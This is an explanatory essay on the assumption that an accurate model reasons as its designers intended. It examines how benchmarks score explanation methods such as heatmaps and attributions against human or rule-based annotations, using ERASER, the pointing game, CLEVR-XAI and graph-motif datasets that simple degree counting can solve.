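# Does an accurate model reason as intended? The assumption behind tests of AI explanations

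## What the assumption says and why tests of explanations need it

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain the predictions of trained models. A model is a function that a training program has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as "cat" or "refuse the loan". It is easy to count how often the predictions are right but hard to find out what in the input led to them, because a neural network spreads its computation over millions of numbers that no person chose. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, but these often disagree about the same prediction, so the explanations need testing too. Many of the tests rely on the same inference, that a model which predicts accurately must be using the evidence its designers had in mind.

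*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two uses of explanations. A clinician may use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a US lender that turns down an applicant must by law state its principal reasons. In both cases, an explanation that misdescribes the model does harm even when the prediction is correct.

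### What a feature attribution is

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method, and found that the most common type of explanation was the feature attribution. A feature is a piece of the input, such as a pixel or patch of an image, a word in a text, or a column in a table. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one prediction. For an image, software can overlay these numbers on the picture as colours, warm for high values and cold for low ones, to produce a heatmap. If a heatmap shows red over the ears in a photograph of a cat, then according to the attribution, the ears did most to produce the answer "cat".

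There are many ways to get the numbers. The simplest is to remove a piece and see how far the model's score falls, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write as

e_j = f(x) − f(x \ S_j)

where f(x) is the model's score for the input x, and x \ S_j is the same input with the piece S_j altered or taken out. Suppose a model gives "cat" a score of 0.9 for the whole photograph and 0.3 once someone has greyed out the ears. The ears then get 0.6. Other methods work from the model's gradients (how fast the score changes as each pixel changes) or average over many combinations of removed pieces. They all end in the same kind of object, a list of numbers, and two methods can return quite different lists for the same prediction.

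### The intended rationale, the model's basis and the explanation

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that shows a cat and a litter box. The intended rationale is what the people who set up the task expect, which is that the cat's body leads to the answer "cat". The model's basis is whatever the trained model actually responds to, which may be the litter box, together with the computation it performs on it. The explanation is the heatmap that some method produces afterwards. As Lobet and Chiaromonte point out, a heatmap can highlight the cat when the model relied on the litter box.

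Designers can write down only the intended rationale in advance. It belongs to the task, so they know it before any model exists and can pay someone to outline every cat. This record, here the outline, is the reference annotation, which most of the literature calls "ground truth". The model's basis forms during training and can differ between two models trained on the same pictures, and nobody can simply read it from the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem: anyone who had the true explanation of a model would already have a good explanation and would not need a method to find one.

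The term "ground truth" is confusing because it has two meanings, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish. The first is the features responsible for the label, in the world or in the program that generated the data. The second is the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationship. An outline around a cat is ground truth in the first sense, but a test of explanations needs ground truth in the second.

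### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg drew the matching distinction for explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece on language-processing models. Faithfulness (also called "fidelity" or "correctness") is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

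They draw two rules from this that bear on annotations. A test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation's quality, because people who could judge that would have to understand the model already. It also should not use gold labels supplied by people, because those labels reflect beliefs about what the model *should* do and so shift the test towards measuring plausibility. Read strictly, the second rule forbids scoring a heatmap against a human-drawn outline and calling the result faithfulness. The outline records what a person expects, and agreement with that expectation is plausibility by definition. To conclude anything about the model from this agreement, the tester also needs a reason to think that the model meets the expectation.

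The two qualities also diverge in experiments. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of using explanations during training, on data with a planted shortcut, which is evidence that predicts the label in that data but isn't part of the intended rationale. One of the training methods could make models more robust when the shortcut changed, while the measured faithfulness of their explanations fell. The paper concludes that one cannot infer faithfulness from plausibility, robustness or agreement with a rationale.

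Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, a model's decision process is not directly observable. Every measure is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the proxies can also conflict. One keeps only the words that the explanation marks as important and checks that the prediction still holds. Another deletes those words and checks that the prediction no longer holds. A third changes the input in many small ways and compares the changes in score with those predicted from the attribution. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for any two of these three measures, there are cases in which they rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An annotation looks attractive by comparison because it is independent of both the model and the explanation method, and anyone can reuse it once it exists.

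### The inference, step by step

A test that scores explanations against annotations argues as follows.

1. The model predicts accurately.
2. So the model's basis is the intended rationale.
3. So the match between an explanation and the reference annotation measures the explanation's faithfulness.

Anyone with a labelled test set can check the first statement, that the model is accurate. The accuracy assumption is the step from there to the statement that the model bases its predictions on the intended rationale. The conclusion then requires little more than an annotation that records this rationale correctly, and whether it does depends on who made it and how.

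High accuracy shows that a model uses something that carries information about the label, because a model that ignores its input cannot beat guessing. But the accuracy assumption requires more, namely that an accurate model follows the intended rationale. A model that followed that rationale without error would be accurate, but an accurate model need not follow it. For example, a model that recognises cats by the litter box may label the photographs as accurately as one that recognises them by their bodies.

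A model f is perfectly accurate on inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ when f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. This condition constrains the outputs of f on those inputs, but not how f arrives at them or what f would return for other inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues call the outputs the "what" of a task and the way a model arrives at them the "how", and they note that ordinary training supplies only the "what". If cars in the training pictures nearly always stand on highways, ordinary training does not stop a model from recognising the highway alone, and such a model can still do very well on new pictures from the same source.

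The inference therefore also needs the premise that, on these data, the model could have reached this accuracy only by using the intended rationale. A weaker premise would also do, that other ways of reaching it exist but training does not lead to them. Papers seldom state either one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the literature relies on a closely related assumption, which they call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The accuracy assumption nearly follows from this. A model with perfect accuracy makes the same predictions as an ideal model that applies the intended rationale perfectly, so it must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote the Model Assumption down so that others could debate its merits. A very small example is enough to refute it, at least where "the same predictions" means the same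 predictions on a test set.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose each photograph has two features, A (a cat) and B (a litter box), each either present (1) or absent (0). The label is 1 when there is a cat. Half the photographs in the data have both features and half have neither, so A and B always agree. The designers' annotation marks A.

Three models are right every time on these data. "Use A" returns the value of A, "use B" returns the value of B, and "use A and B" returns 1 only if both are present. We explain each model's answer for a photograph with both features using the removal formula, which removes a feature by setting it to 0. For these three models, the formula gives a faithful attribution. We score each attribution by the share of its total that falls on A.

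| Model | Accuracy on the data | Answer for a cat without a litter box | Answer for a litter box without a cat | Faithful attribution (A, B) | Score against the annotation "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use A | 100% | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 100% |
| use B | 100% | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0% |
| use A and B | 100% | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 50% |

The explanations are equally faithful, but their scores in the last column range from 0% to 100% because the models differ. The columns for the two missing kinds of photograph show where the models differ, and these differences don't affect accuracy on the original data.

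The problem is worse when the test compares methods. A rival method that never consults the model and highlights any cat it finds would score 100% for all three models. On "use B", it would describe the model completely wrongly and still beat the faithful method by the widest possible margin. Something close to this has happened with real heatmaps. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment on a method called Guided Backpropagation, in which the experimenters replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The heatmaps grew noisier, but their outlines stayed clear throughout, as if the method were mostly detecting edges in the picture.

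The split in the toy case also appears in trained networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and made two of these properties agree perfectly, so that either one was enough to predict the label. They trained two standard image networks, then fitted a linear readout to the networks' internal activations to see which property it could recover. When shape and colour agreed, colour was nearly perfectly recoverable from one of the networks, AlexNet, and shape considerably less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture agreed, shape was easier to recover. This is only indirect evidence of what the networks relied on, because a property can be recoverable from a network's activations without affecting its output. Still, the property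 that was easier to recover after training was also the easier one to recover from the *untrained* network, which doesn't depend on what a designer intended. Someone who had annotated shape in the shape-and-colour images would have had good reason to doubt that AlexNet relied on it.

An experiment in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) matches the table even more closely. Its data contained two correlated quantities, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. A program that searches for a short formula found one that used only x₁x₂ ("use A"), while a neural network trained for the same task based its predictions on the sum of the two quantities ("use A and B").

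In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared the SHAP values of models that gave identical predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. SHAP is a widely used attribution method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. In 35.4% of cases, the two models' rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between kinds of model, with tree-based models agreeing among themselves but not with linear ones. SHAP values may describe either model badly, but they depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Leaving estimation error aside, two models with different values must therefore behave differently somewhere, either in their exact scores or on inputs that the comparison of predictions did not cover.

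Lobet and Chiaromonte built networks whose attributions are the quantities the network adds up to form its prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. One version classified a set of synthetic shapes with high accuracy, but its attributions matched the annotated shapes at about the level of chance. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum match with an annotation. The network may still have used the shapes. Lobet and Chiaromonte think that an early part of it had already computed the answer and a later part only passed it on, in coefficients that meant nothing as a picture.

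### How common the practice is

The best count comes from *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of automatic tests for explanations (VXAI is short for the evaluation of explainable AI). They reviewed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, then sorted these metrics into 41 groups. The largest group, comparison with annotated datasets, has 119 references, of which 69 use human annotation and 50 use synthetic data. The next largest, which removes features in the order the explanation ranks them, has 75, and the median group has 5. So roughly a third of the papers that proposed a way to test explanations proposed some form of comparison with annotated data. The review left out papers that only applied an existing metric, and there are presumably many more of those.

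The informal version is common too. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers in their review relied only on anecdotal evidence, which usually means a few example explanations that look sensible. A reader who accepts a heatmap because it covers the cat makes the same inference without calculating anything. Nauta and colleagues also repeat an older warning that an explanation's correctness may be unrelated to the model's accuracy.

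An early quantitative example is the evaluation of class activation maps, a heatmap method for image networks. Its developers drew a box around the hottest region of each heatmap and counted a success when it overlapped enough with the box that people had drawn around the object. Mucsányi and colleagues object that such a score accounts for the image and the label but not the model, although the true explanation depends on all three. Recent authors tend to make more careful claims. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) treats strong overlap with words that people marked as a good sign that a method has picked sensible evidence, but acknowledges that the overlap may not reflect the network's actual reasoning. *ShapBPT* (2026), which scores heatmaps against object outlines, acknowledges that a network may classify an object from partial details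 or weak correlations. It then repeats the comparison with an artificial model built to follow the outlines.

Dembinsky and colleagues write that comparing explanations with human or synthetic annotation rests on the central assumption that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale". They do not defend this assumption, and elsewhere in the review they give reasons to doubt it. They see no reason to assume that a model's rationale matches a human one. A truthful explanation of an implausible model gets a low score, and a trivial method that always points at the centre of the image can get a high one, because people tend to centre the object when they take a photograph. They consider synthetic data better because the maker can try to allow only one valid rationale, but they note that published datasets do not always achieve this. They therefore class human annotation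 as a test of plausibility and reserve faithfulness for data with a unique rationale.

They also pass on a safeguard from earlier work, scoring explanations only for inputs where the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident. This sensibly keeps the model's mistakes from counting against the explanation method, but it also applies the accuracy assumption to each input separately. In the photographs with cats and litter boxes, every prediction is correct, so the filter has no mistakes to remove, and the faithful explanation of "use B" still scores zero.

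## Choosing the reference: human annotation or a known labelling rule

A reference annotation can come from people or from a rule. People can mark the words or outline the objects that they think justify a label. Alternatively, a program can generate each example and its label using a known rule, which specifies the part of the input that determines the label. The two kinds of annotation differ in how exactly they record the intended rationale and in how much reason they give to believe that an accurate model follows it.

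### Words that people marked

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which later studies of text models have often reused, is a collection of seven datasets whose annotators marked the evidence for each label, such as the phrases that make a film review positive or the sentences in a Wikipedia article that refute a claim. Annotators largely agreed with each other, with average Cohen's kappa scores from 0.62 to 0.85 on six of the datasets. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

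So the marks record a shared expectation, but this expectation depends partly on the instructions. The e-SNLI task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For neutral pairs, the instructions let annotators mark words only in the second sentence, although nobody can tell that a pair is neutral without reading both. A model that properly compares the two sentences therefore can't fully match the reference. Annotators may also stop once they have marked enough evidence. If a long review contains a dozen enthusiastic phrases and they mark only some, an explanation that picks out the others loses points. For parts of some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected new annotations that covered all the supporting evidence.

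Because agreement with people measures only plausibility, ERASER also includes tests that remove words, and the two kinds of test can favour different methods. One comparison used attention weights and LIME to explain the same film-review model. Attention weights are the numbers that set how much each word counts when some networks combine words. LIME removes random words many times and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. Attention matched the human marks better, scoring 0.42 out of 1 against LIME's 0.28. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's original prediction by 0.19 on average, against 0.13 for attention. Across ERASER's seven datasets, attention matched people better than LIME on five, while LIME did better on the removal test on all seven. Removal tests are also only proxies, but these results suggest that choosing a method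 by its agreement with annotators would usually have meant choosing the one whose top words mattered less to the model.

ERASER also compares accuracy and agreement more directly, using models with two parts, one that selects words and one that predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues trained one version on the labels only and another on the human marks as well. On e-SNLI, the two versions predicted labels almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but they used quite different words. The F1 scores for the overlap between their selected words and the human marks were 0.26 and 0.69.

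### Testing the human marks themselves

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, turned the usual test round. They treated the human marks as if they were an explanation and checked how well they described trained models. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a large pretrained language network. If p is the probability that a model gives to its own prediction, their two measures are

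sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the marked words))

Suppose p is 0.9 for the full text, 0.8 for the marked words alone and 0.5 for the text without them. Sufficiency is then 0.9 and comprehensiveness 0.4. If a confident model used only the marked words, both should be close to 1.

For RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Its sufficiency was lower than that of logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets, although the accuracy assumption would suggest the opposite. This comparison is not quite fair, because a model whose probabilities barely move will get high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness whichever words are marked, and the simpler models did have very low comprehensiveness. Comparing RoBERTa with itself during training avoids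 this problem. Its accuracy levelled off after one pass through the data, but both measures kept fluctuating, in some cases a lot. So how much the model depended on the marked words could change while its accuracy stayed the same.

Carton and colleagues traced the low scores to several causes. Sometimes the annotator marked too little. In a fact-checking example about an album's release year, the annotator left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In an abusive Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one, so the model could still use the other, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. In other cases the model was at fault. "Sits" and "laying" are enough for a person to see that two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other, but they were not enough for the model. The measure can also be misleading. A comment without any attack has nothing to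 mark, and if a model answers "no attack" even for an empty text, the empty annotation looks almost perfectly sufficient.

A text reduced to its marked words also looks unlike anything the model saw in training. Carton and colleagues therefore retrained RoBERTa on the marked words alone. This raised its accuracy on these reduced texts on four of the six datasets, and on three of those four it beat the model trained and tested on full texts. So the marked words often contain enough information to predict the label, even where a model trained on full texts also uses other words. This is the difference between the two meanings of "ground truth". Carton and colleagues conclude that one cannot simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

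### Object outlines and the pointing game

For images, the usual human annotation is a box or outline around an object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simple way to use it, called the pointing game. The tester names a category that is present in the image, such as "dog", and asks the explanation method for a heatmap for that category. The result is a hit if the hottest point lies on an annotated dog or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise. The score is the proportion of hits in each category, averaged over categories. The heatmap does not have to cover the whole object, which is sensible because a model may need only part of it. But in its original form the game ignores whether the model classified the image correctly, so it does not check even the first statement of the inference, that the model is accurate.

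A miss in the pointing game is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues show a heatmap for "sink" whose hottest point is on the faucet, and they call this a failure because the two objects often occur together. But if the classifier had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the heatmap was right despite the miss. Elsewhere in the same paper, the heatmap for "father" concentrated on the child, and they took this instead as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with the presence of a child. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) addresses this ambiguity with a second test of whether the highlighted regions matter to the classifier. A heatmap that fails the pointing game but passes this test suggests that the model works well in an unexpected way.

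A hit can also mean little. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, regardless of the model. On PASCAL VOC07, a standard set of photographs with boxes around the objects, it scored 69.5%. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an explanation method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 68.1% on one of the networks.

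Geometry explains much of this, because a box more than half as wide and more than half as high as the image contains the centre wherever it lies. With smaller objects, the guess benefits from photographers' habit of centring them. Zhang and colleagues also report results for a difficult subset, in which the boxes for the named category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. A box more than half as wide and half as high as the image covers more than a quarter of it, so this subset excludes every image where size alone guarantees a hit. On this subset, the centre guess fell to 42.6%. On COCO, which has more crowded images and exact outlines instead of boxes, it scored 27.7% on all images and 19.4% on the difficult ones.

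Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that guessing the centre was surprisingly accurate on the ImageNet photographs as well. They made the game harder by keeping only the hottest region of the heatmap, up to a chosen share of its total, and requiring all of that region to lie inside the box. Ties cause another problem, which *Playing the network backward* (2026) measured. Some methods give one value to a whole patch of the image, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum, and a common software package counts a hit if any of them touches the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage that LIME and a version of SHAP had.

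### References that follow from the task

A known labelling rule avoids human annotators' omissions and disagreements. Some dataset creators plant the evidence themselves, by altering existing data or attaching a small pattern to a graph. However, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) warn in *BAGEL* that a network may not have used the planted pattern.

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) takes its reference for text from the task definition. The model gets a question and a passage and must predict whether the passage contains the answer. The reference is the sentence that contains the answer. The paper states the accuracy assumption explicitly, saying that a successful model "must base its prediction on these rationales" because removing this sentence removes the answer and so changes the correct prediction.

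Unlike most authors, Rychener and colleagues also checked their reference. For one of their two models, the probabilities were almost always 0 or 1, so the average change in probability is also the share of predictions that flipped. On passages from Wikipedia, keeping only the answer sentence flipped 3% of the predictions, and removing it flipped 62%. They take this as confirmation that their reference is accurate, but in about 38% of cases the model still predicted that the passage contained the answer after the answer sentence was removed. On Reddit posts, the figure was 46%. The answer sentence was therefore enough for nearly all of these predictions but necessary for only some of them. In the other cases, another sentence may have repeated the answer, or the model may have responded to a general fit between question and passage.

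### The case for controlled scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, make the most detailed case for a known rule. They object to using outlines drawn on photographs as the reference because classifiers also use the context around an object. A classifier can fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or report a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. They therefore built their benchmark with the generator behind CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes and questions about them.

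Each of their 10,000 scenes shows between 3 and 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The generator randomises each object's position, colour, size, shape and material. It also produces questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and stores each as a short program. For this question, the program finds the tiny cyan sphere and returns its material. Running the program on the stored description of the scene gives the correct answer and identifies the object it came from. That object's pixels form the mask, which is the reference annotation. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that also involve comparing, counting or relating objects.

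Arras and colleagues argue that an accurate model should be using the target object, for several reasons:

- The background is the same in every scene, so it carries no information about the answer.
- Objects lie at random places, so a model gains nothing by favouring the centre.
- Objects often stand close together or partly hide each other, which makes it hard to infer a shape from the empty space around it.
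- The question determines which object matters, and the same image comes with several questions. A model that processed the image in the same way for every question could not answer them.
- If the question is about an object's colour, only the object itself shows the answer.

The network, a standard design for this task, answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Guessing would be right about one time in eight for colours and one time in two for sizes. The argument that an accurate model must be using the annotated object is weaker for most photographs.

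The design also guards against the rival method from the toy example, which highlights any cat without using the model, because the image alone doesn't show which object the question is about. The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, and all the objects in a scene together cover 2,654. A heatmap spread evenly over all the objects would therefore have only about 16% of its total on the target, and one spread evenly over the whole image would have less than 3% there.

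The argument still has gaps. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the masks leave out the objects' shadows, which could reveal a shape. To validate the masks, they also scored the colour questions separately, since the answers to these must come from the object. The results hardly changed, and they conclude that the network concentrates on the target whatever the question asks. But this check relies on the same explanation methods that the masks are supposed to test. Their evaluation deliberately uses only unmodified images, so they did not test whether changing the target would change the answer.

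### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues introduced two scores, both between 0 and 1. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / total relevance

Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the mask has K pixels, take the K hottest pixels in the image and count how many of them lie in the mask:

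rank accuracy = (number of the K hottest pixels inside the mask) / K

Suppose an image has eight pixels, three of them in the mask.

| Heatmap | Values inside the mask | Values outside | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| B | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

In both heatmaps, two of the three hottest pixels are in the mask. But B has one very hot pixel outside the mask, which halves its mass accuracy and leaves its rank accuracy unchanged. Neither score requires the heatmap to fill the mask evenly, although rank accuracy reaches 1 only if every pixel in the mask ranks above every pixel outside it.

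### What the scores were

Arras and colleagues scored only questions that the network had answered correctly, since a wrong answer may come from looking at the wrong object. Asked for the colour of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown", and the heatmaps lay on a brown cylinder. It also called a red ball brown, but LRP put 0.88 of the relevance on the correct ball, so the network had apparently found the object and misjudged its colour. For the complex questions, the researchers also left out counting, where accuracy was as low as 72% for some question types, and questions about whether something exists when the correct answer was no.

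The table gives average scores for five of the methods. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last image-processing layer.

| Method | Simple questions, mass | Simple questions, rank | Complex questions, narrowest mask, mass | Complex questions, widest question-based mask, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
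| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

LRP's score of 0.85 is good evidence about both the network and the method. LRP gets information about the question only through the network, so its heatmaps would be unlikely to fall on the right object this often unless the network treated that object differently from the others.

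Low scores are less informative. Arras and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's result to the way it averages gradients, but resolution probably matters too. Based on the layer sizes they report, Grad-CAM's heatmap has 7 × 7 cells before enlargement, and one cell covers more of the image than the average small target. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for targets of more than 1,000 pixels.

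The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method to maximise its agreement with the masks on the simple questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 after this tuning, but 0.27 with the black starting image its inventors used. If the network used something outside the target, this tuning would favour settings that hide it.

The ranking contradicts the experiment with randomised weights, which Guided Backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that such tests are too far removed from the actual prediction. But both results could be right, since a heatmap can depend partly on the question and still copy a good deal from the image's edges.

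Scores also rose with the network's confidence. For predictions with a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.90. Arras and colleagues suggest that on harder questions the network is uncertain between several objects, which spreads the relevance over them. If so, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would score below 1 on those questions, because the mask would not quite match what the model used to reach its correct answer.

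The reference is harder to define for the complex questions. For a question about the objects that are the same size as the shiny ball, the narrowest mask contains only the ball, which the program has to identify uniquely. A wider one adds the objects of the same size. The widest question-based mask contains every object that any step of the program returned, including other shiny things from the steps leading to the ball. Arras and colleagues write that there is no unique way to define the relevant objects here, and they report all three masks, along with one of all the objects in the scene.

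The choice of mask hardly changes the order of the methods, but it does change the gaps between their scores. LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.15 on the narrowest mask to 0.04 on the widest question-based one, while Integrated Gradients' lead over Guided Backpropagation grows from 0.02 to 0.16. The program determines the correct answer exactly, but a network can reach the same answer by different steps, so we can't tell from the program which mask comes closest to what the network used.

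## Checking whether the data allow another way to the right answer

Even when a program produces the labels, a network may reach the right answer by a method the program does not use. Whether such a method exists depends on the data, so someone planning a test of explanations can look for one before training a model. If a single rule predicts every label without following the intended rationale, accuracy cannot show whether a model uses the rule or the rationale.

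A dataset often allows many quite different models with about the same, lowest error. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, there are over 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the smallest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, each time from new random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Some differences between models don't matter for a test of explanations, since two formulas can combine the same features in different ways. The harmful case is redundant evidence, where two or more sets of features are each enough to predict the label.

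### Graph benchmarks that simple counting can solve

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The number of edges at a node is its degree. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers it has information from nodes two steps away. To test explanations of such networks, researchers often generate random graphs and attach a motif, a small fixed pattern that determines the label. The motif serves as the reference annotation.

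Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three networks on four benchmarks of this kind. In BA2grid, class 1 graphs contain a 3 × 3 grid and class 0 graphs have no motif. In BA2Motif, graphs in one class contain a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) and graphs in the other contain a ring of five nodes. In GridHouse, class 1 graphs have both a grid and a house, while class 0 graphs have only one of them. In HouseColors, the label depends on the colour of the house. Two of the networks, GIN and GC, stack separately trained layers. The third, GESN, repeats a single layer with fixed random weights and learns only the final step from node values to a label. The best version of each network classified every graph in the training, validation and test data correctly.

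On three of the four benchmarks, the average degree of a graph is enough to tell its class.

| Benchmark | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 |
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 |

Any threshold between 1.93 and 2.20 classifies BA2grid perfectly, and nobody has to look for a grid.

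The gaps arise because each edge adds 1 to the degree of two nodes, so a graph with N nodes and E edges has an average degree of 2E/N. The plain BA2grid graphs have an average below 2 because they are trees, which have no loops and always have N − 1 edges. A grid has 12 edges for its 9 nodes. If one edge attaches it to a tree, the whole graph has N + 3 edges and an average degree of 2 + 6/N, which is above 2 however large the graph is. In BA2Motif, the house has one more edge than the ring, so a graph of 25 nodes has an average degree of 2 × 26/25 = 2.08 with a house and 2 × 25/25 = 2.00 with a ring. Generating more graphs in the same way would therefore not close the gaps. The gap in GridHouse is narrow enough that a wider range of graph sizes would close it, but the difference E − N would still separate the classes.

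### How the scores change with the annotation

Fontanesi and colleagues turned the degree rule into a second annotation that marks the nodes of high degree, since these raise the average. They scored the same explanations against both annotations. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen marked node ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The table shows two methods, Integrated Gradients and CAM. CAM here splits the network's final score into one contribution per node.

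| Benchmark | Network | CAM, motif | CAM, degree | Integrated Gradients, motif | Integrated Gradients, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.808 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GC | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| BA2Motif | GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
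| GridHouse | GESN | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.987 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.953 | 0.9 | 0.823 | 1.0 |

On BA2grid, CAM's explanations of GESN score only 0.806 against the motif annotation but match the degree annotation perfectly. For GC, the score falls from 1.0 against the motif annotation to 0.731 against the degree annotation. A tester who had only the motif annotation would probably have blamed CAM for the lower score on GESN, although CAM may have described that network correctly.

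Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned the degree rule and that GIN and GC learned the motif. This is partly circular, because they infer what each network uses from explanations, and these benchmarks are meant to test whether explanations can be trusted. The results also depend heavily on the explanation method. In four of the six rows for GIN and GC, CAM fits the motif better while Integrated Gradients fits the degree annotation better. They attribute this to the use of gradients, which may favour well-connected nodes when the node features carry no information. But for GC on BA2Motif, both methods fit the degree annotation better, which contradicts the general conclusion. They also set aside a third method, GNNExplainer, because its scores against the motif annotation were mostly close to those of random explanations.

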